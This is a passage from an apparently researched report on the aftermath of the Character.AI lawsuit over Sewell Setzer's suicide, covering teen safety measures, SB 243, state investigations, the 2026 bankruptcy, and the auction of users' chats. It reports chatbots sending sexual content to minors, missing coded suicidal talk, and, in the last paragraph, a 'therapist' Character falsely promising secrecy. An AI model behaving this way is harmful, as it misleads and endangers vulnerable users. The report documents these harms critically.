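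The pop-up would probably have appeared when Sewell wrote openly about killing himself, but almost certainly not during the last exchange, because "come home" does not mention suicide. In Barron's account, the Daenerys Character already tended to discourage suicide when Sewell named it, so a pop-up that depends on explicit words would mostly have repeated that discouragement rather than helped in the last exchange, when he most needed it.

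In December 2024, three days after the Texas families sued, the company announced a separate LLM for users under 18. It had stricter limits on romantic and sexual replies, and extra filters checked what a teenager typed and what the LLM wrote. In March 2025 the company added a weekly email telling parents how long their child had spent on the app and which Characters the child used most, but not what the messages said. The teenager had to set this up by entering a parent's email address, so it would have alerted Sewell's parents, who had never heard of the app, only if he had chosen to tell them.

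Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested the teenagers' version in 2025. Adults using accounts registered to children talked with 50 Characters for 50 hours and logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The groups wanted tighter rules and chose what to type, as Garcia's lawyers had in their tests. But the groups' test was far larger and took place after the new LLM's release, so it is good evidence that the stricter version did not reliably block sexual content.

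On 29 October 2025 Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit. Teenagers could still use Characters to make stories and videos. To find users who had lied about their age, the company combined its own age-estimation software with checks by outside firms.

The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators, not to Garcia's suit. In a statement quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, it called the steps "extraordinary" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers". The headline of Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025) also mentions the lawsuits. The families' suits very likely contributed, since they had produced much of the news coverage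 and some of the regulators' interest, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other pressures.

Garcia's lawyers had proposed an adults-only app in their first complaint, and the company had now adopted most of that idea. Its effect on a boy like Sewell would depend on the age check, because he had often got around his parents' restrictions and might well have tried to get around a ban too.

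Giella also describes measures from 2026, including more help for users who mention self-harm and closer monitoring of conversations. These measures did not make the Characters safe for adults in distress, judging by the poor results in Liao and colleagues' tests that summer.

### The Senate hearing and California's law

Garcia testified on 16 September 2025 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The other parents who spoke were the anonymous mother from the Texas case and Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT. Nobody testified for Character Technologies. Much of what is publicly known about discovery in Garcia's case comes from the court papers she attached to her statement.

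Six weeks later Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. The original bill would have banned AI companions for minors, required companies to verify users' ages, and made it a crime to offer a chatbot that encourages a minor to commit suicide. Garcia had asked the senators for similar protections. Character Technologies announced its own ban the next day.

California acted sooner, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. Garcia had urged legislators to pass it, and Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, cited Sewell's death in arguing for it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

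Under the law, a company must tell users that they are talking with an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a procedure for handling talk of suicide, including a referral to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

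Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family in Garcia's position could therefore sue over a specific missing safeguard without first showing that a chatbot is a product, but they would still have to prove that the violation caused the injury.

The rules on sexual content are narrower than Garcia wanted. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent explicit images and to stop the chatbot from directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Much of the written role-play in Sewell's chats might fall outside that wording.

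### State investigations and Kentucky's suit

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, had meanwhile begun investigating the company. The best evidence of a direct link to Garcia's case is a press release from the Massachusetts attorney general's office, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). According to the release, several states, including Massachusetts, began investigating after a 2024 wrongful death suit over a child whose suicidal thoughts the chatbots allegedly reinforced. That description fits only Garcia's suit. The office did not list the other states.

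Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, a day after the families' settlement became public. The settlement resolved only the families' claims, so it did not prevent the state's suit.

A state also has an easier task than Garcia did, because it can usually win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the company caused a death.

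*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) summarizes the data allegations in Kentucky's case. Coleman alleged that the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, and that it used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its LLM while hiding that it did so. The first allegation doesn't apply to Sewell, who was 14. The second closely resembles Garcia's unjust enrichment claim, which the settlement ended before anyone could test it. The company has since acknowledged part of the second allegation in its training documentation, which, according to Jones, discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions.

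Other states drew on Kentucky's complaint when the company went bankrupt. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice that dozens of attorneys general filed on 14 October. Citing Kentucky, they said the company's own records listed more than 21.6 million US accounts. They also alleged that the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". Garcia's lawyers had made a similar allegation about what the company knew, and no court has ruled on it in either case.

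### Computing costs and legal costs

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

The company explained its bankruptcy slightly differently in public and in court. In public, chief executive Colin Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A court filing instead listed the company's high costs first, then added "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

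Adams also filed a declaration with figures that allow a rough comparison of the two causes. Bot Mutiny collects them from 404 Media's reporting. The 2026 averages below are the January to August totals divided by eight.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
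| Highest subscription revenue | $2.8 million |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

In 2026 the company's monthly computing costs exceeded its highest-ever monthly revenue. Even with that revenue and no legal bills, it would have lost about $4 million a month after paying for computing and staff.

The figures also put a rough upper limit on the legal costs. If revenue in August 2026 was no higher than its peak, the company was spending at most about $14 million a month. Computing and staff took about $9.5 million of that, leaving less than $5 million for everything else, including lawyers. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, similarly concluded from the filings that the legal costs were enormous and contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable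 even without them.

The lawsuits may have done more damage indirectly. Companies that lose money on AI usually survive by raising more from investors, who may have been reluctant to fund one that faced several suits over children's deaths. The ban on teenage chat, which the suits probably encouraged, also drove away some of the company's most enthusiastic users. None of the published figures measures either effect.

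Adams described several attempts to cut costs and raise revenue. The company moved to cheaper chips, reduced its staff, introduced advertising in mid-2025 and began selling extras inside the app in early 2026. It also stopped building its own LLMs from scratch and instead further trained open-weight models, which other developers release for anyone to download. The current app therefore probably runs on a different LLM from the one that wrote to Sewell.

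### Whether the company paid the families

Nothing made public by early December 2026 shows whether Character Technologies paid its share of the January settlements, whether an insurer covered it, or whether the families still have claims against the bankrupt company. A company in Chapter 11 must file schedules of what it owns and owes, which should include any unpaid settlement. When Bot Mutiny reviewed the first filings in mid-October, the company had not yet submitted its schedules and had not said in those filings how it would treat the lawsuits.

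Two details weakly suggest that the company had paid. Jones, linking to a court document, wrote in November that Garcia's case had been "settled and dismissed last month". The court had already closed the case conditionally in January, so this was probably the final dismissal. Plaintiffs don't usually agree to a final dismissal until they have their money or a secure promise of it. The company also described its litigation liabilities as "potential", which fits new or unresolved claims better than a signed agreement for a fixed sum.

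The date of any payment could matter too. Under US bankruptcy law, a company can often recover money it paid to a creditor in the 90 days before it filed, so that one creditor doesn't do better than the rest. That period began on 14 July, so the company might be able to recover a payment it made in September, but probably not one it made in the spring.

If the company had not paid the settlement, the families would be in a poor position. A settlement is normally an unsecured debt, which a bankrupt company pays only after its secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The families also could not collect from the app's new owner unless it agreed to take on the debt. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows.

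Bankruptcy also stops most private lawsuits against a company, but states can usually continue suits that enforce consumer protection law. Kentucky could therefore still seek an order about how the company treats children, although it would need the bankruptcy court's permission to collect money.

### The auction

The company planned to sell itself in two parts. Disney offered $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of its intellectual property, but did not bid for the app. Disney was the "stalking horse", a bidder whose early offer sets the minimum price for an auction. A year earlier, it had demanded that the company stop using Disney characters without permission.

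On 14 November Character Technologies named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app. The bidder was formed only the day before, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain debts. It would receive a $350,000 fee if another bidder won. Character Technologies asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal the backer's investment strategy.

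The offer covered users' conversations as well as the software. The records came from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included IP addresses, location data, and risk scores the company gave users it had flagged. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) adds that each chat was linked to the user's profile, and that the states described some chats as sexual conversations with children and others as confidences to "therapist" and "physician" Characters.

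The true number of minors is probably higher than 2.1 million, because for years the app accepted whatever birthday a user typed. The age checks the company introduced in late 2025 would have caught only people still using the app.

In October, before any buyer appeared, 39 states and the District of Columbia proposed nine conditions for anyone who acquired the app and its data. On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon, who is handling the bankruptcy, indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the rules for the sale. The company then published a model contract for buyers. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of the nine conditions in it. The contract transferred assets "as is" and did not count state investigations as a problem serious enough to affect the deal.

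After the company named its opening bidder, a larger group of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked Shannon to reject the bid. Giella's list of them includes Florida, Colorado and New York, the home states of four of the five families who settled in January. In a press release by Duncan (2026), *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, objected that nothing would require the buyer to protect the conversations.

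The states' best legal argument rests on the company's privacy policy, in which it told users that it did not sell their personal information. Under bankruptcy law, a court considering a sale that would break such a promise must first have an independent privacy ombudsman appointed to advise it, and may then approve the sale only if nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. The states argued that state law barred this sale, particularly of chats that users had written as minors. They also argued that a buyer had to provide the safeguards required by state laws on companion chatbots, such as the California law that Garcia had supported.

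The government official who oversees bankruptcies in the region appointed the ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction. Jones argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had collected its data and built its models. But the company was losing millions of dollars a month, and an app loses value quickly if its users leave, so a long delay could have left less money for the company's creditors.

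In the last week of November, Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that the company name its backer. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The company held the auction on 1 December and announced the results the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license for the original $20 million. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails, Immersive Holdings can buy the app.

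The two bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's declared debts even before bankruptcy costs. Unless the buyers take on much of that debt or the company has other money, some creditors will probably not receive all they are owed.

In the same announcement, Character Technologies denied that it was selling information to a data buyer. It wrote that users' records would move with the app so that people could keep their accounts, Characters and chat histories, and that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs.

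This is a real concession on the point that worried the states most, and many adult users probably want to keep their chats. But the exclusion may not fully meet the states' objection, which was to the sale of any chat that a user wrote as a minor. Someone who confided in a Character at 16, in 2023, is now an adult, and the company's wording, "accounts of under-18 users", may not cover that person's old chats. The company also did not say whether it would delete or keep the excluded records.

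Shannon has not yet approved either sale. He is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, instead of 3 and 4 December as first planned. If he approves the sales, the company expects to complete both around 31 December. He could attach privacy conditions to his approval.

### Sewell's chats

The case settled before a court ruled on Garcia's requests about her son's data, including the possible deletion of models built with it. Jones notes that it is unknown whether the company still has Sewell's chats in its dataset or used them to train its models.

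The exclusion of minors should cover Sewell if the company goes by his real age, since he would not have turned 18 until March 2027. But he had at least two usernames, including one that he probably created secretly on his mother's computer, and the dates of birth he entered are not public. If he registered as an adult on any account, a search for minors' accounts would miss it. The company knows his usernames from the lawsuit and could easily exclude those accounts by hand, but it has not announced that it will.

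Removing the chats would not necessarily remove what an LLM had learned from them, because a model can retain traces of its training text, which people can sometimes extract. The states therefore asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and also the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy such models. In 2022, for example, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete any algorithms it had built with data from young children in its Kurbo program.

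The bankruptcy court could apply the same remedy only to what the company still owns. Google licensed the company's LLM in August 2024, six months after Sewell's last messages. If his chats were used to train that LLM, an order against Smirks and Pangs would not affect Google's copy.

Deleting everything from the company's servers at once could destroy what may be the only complete record of what Sewell and the Characters wrote, including the last messages that the company withheld from his mother as trade secrets. The risk scores, if the company was already using them in 2023, could show whether its systems had detected that he was suicidal. Other families with claims may need similar records. A court order could require the company to give each family its own child's messages and preserve a sealed copy for pending cases, and bar the buyer from using any of them.

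The states told the bankruptcy court that a Character posing as a therapist had made a different promise of secrecy. When two consumer groups tested it, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."
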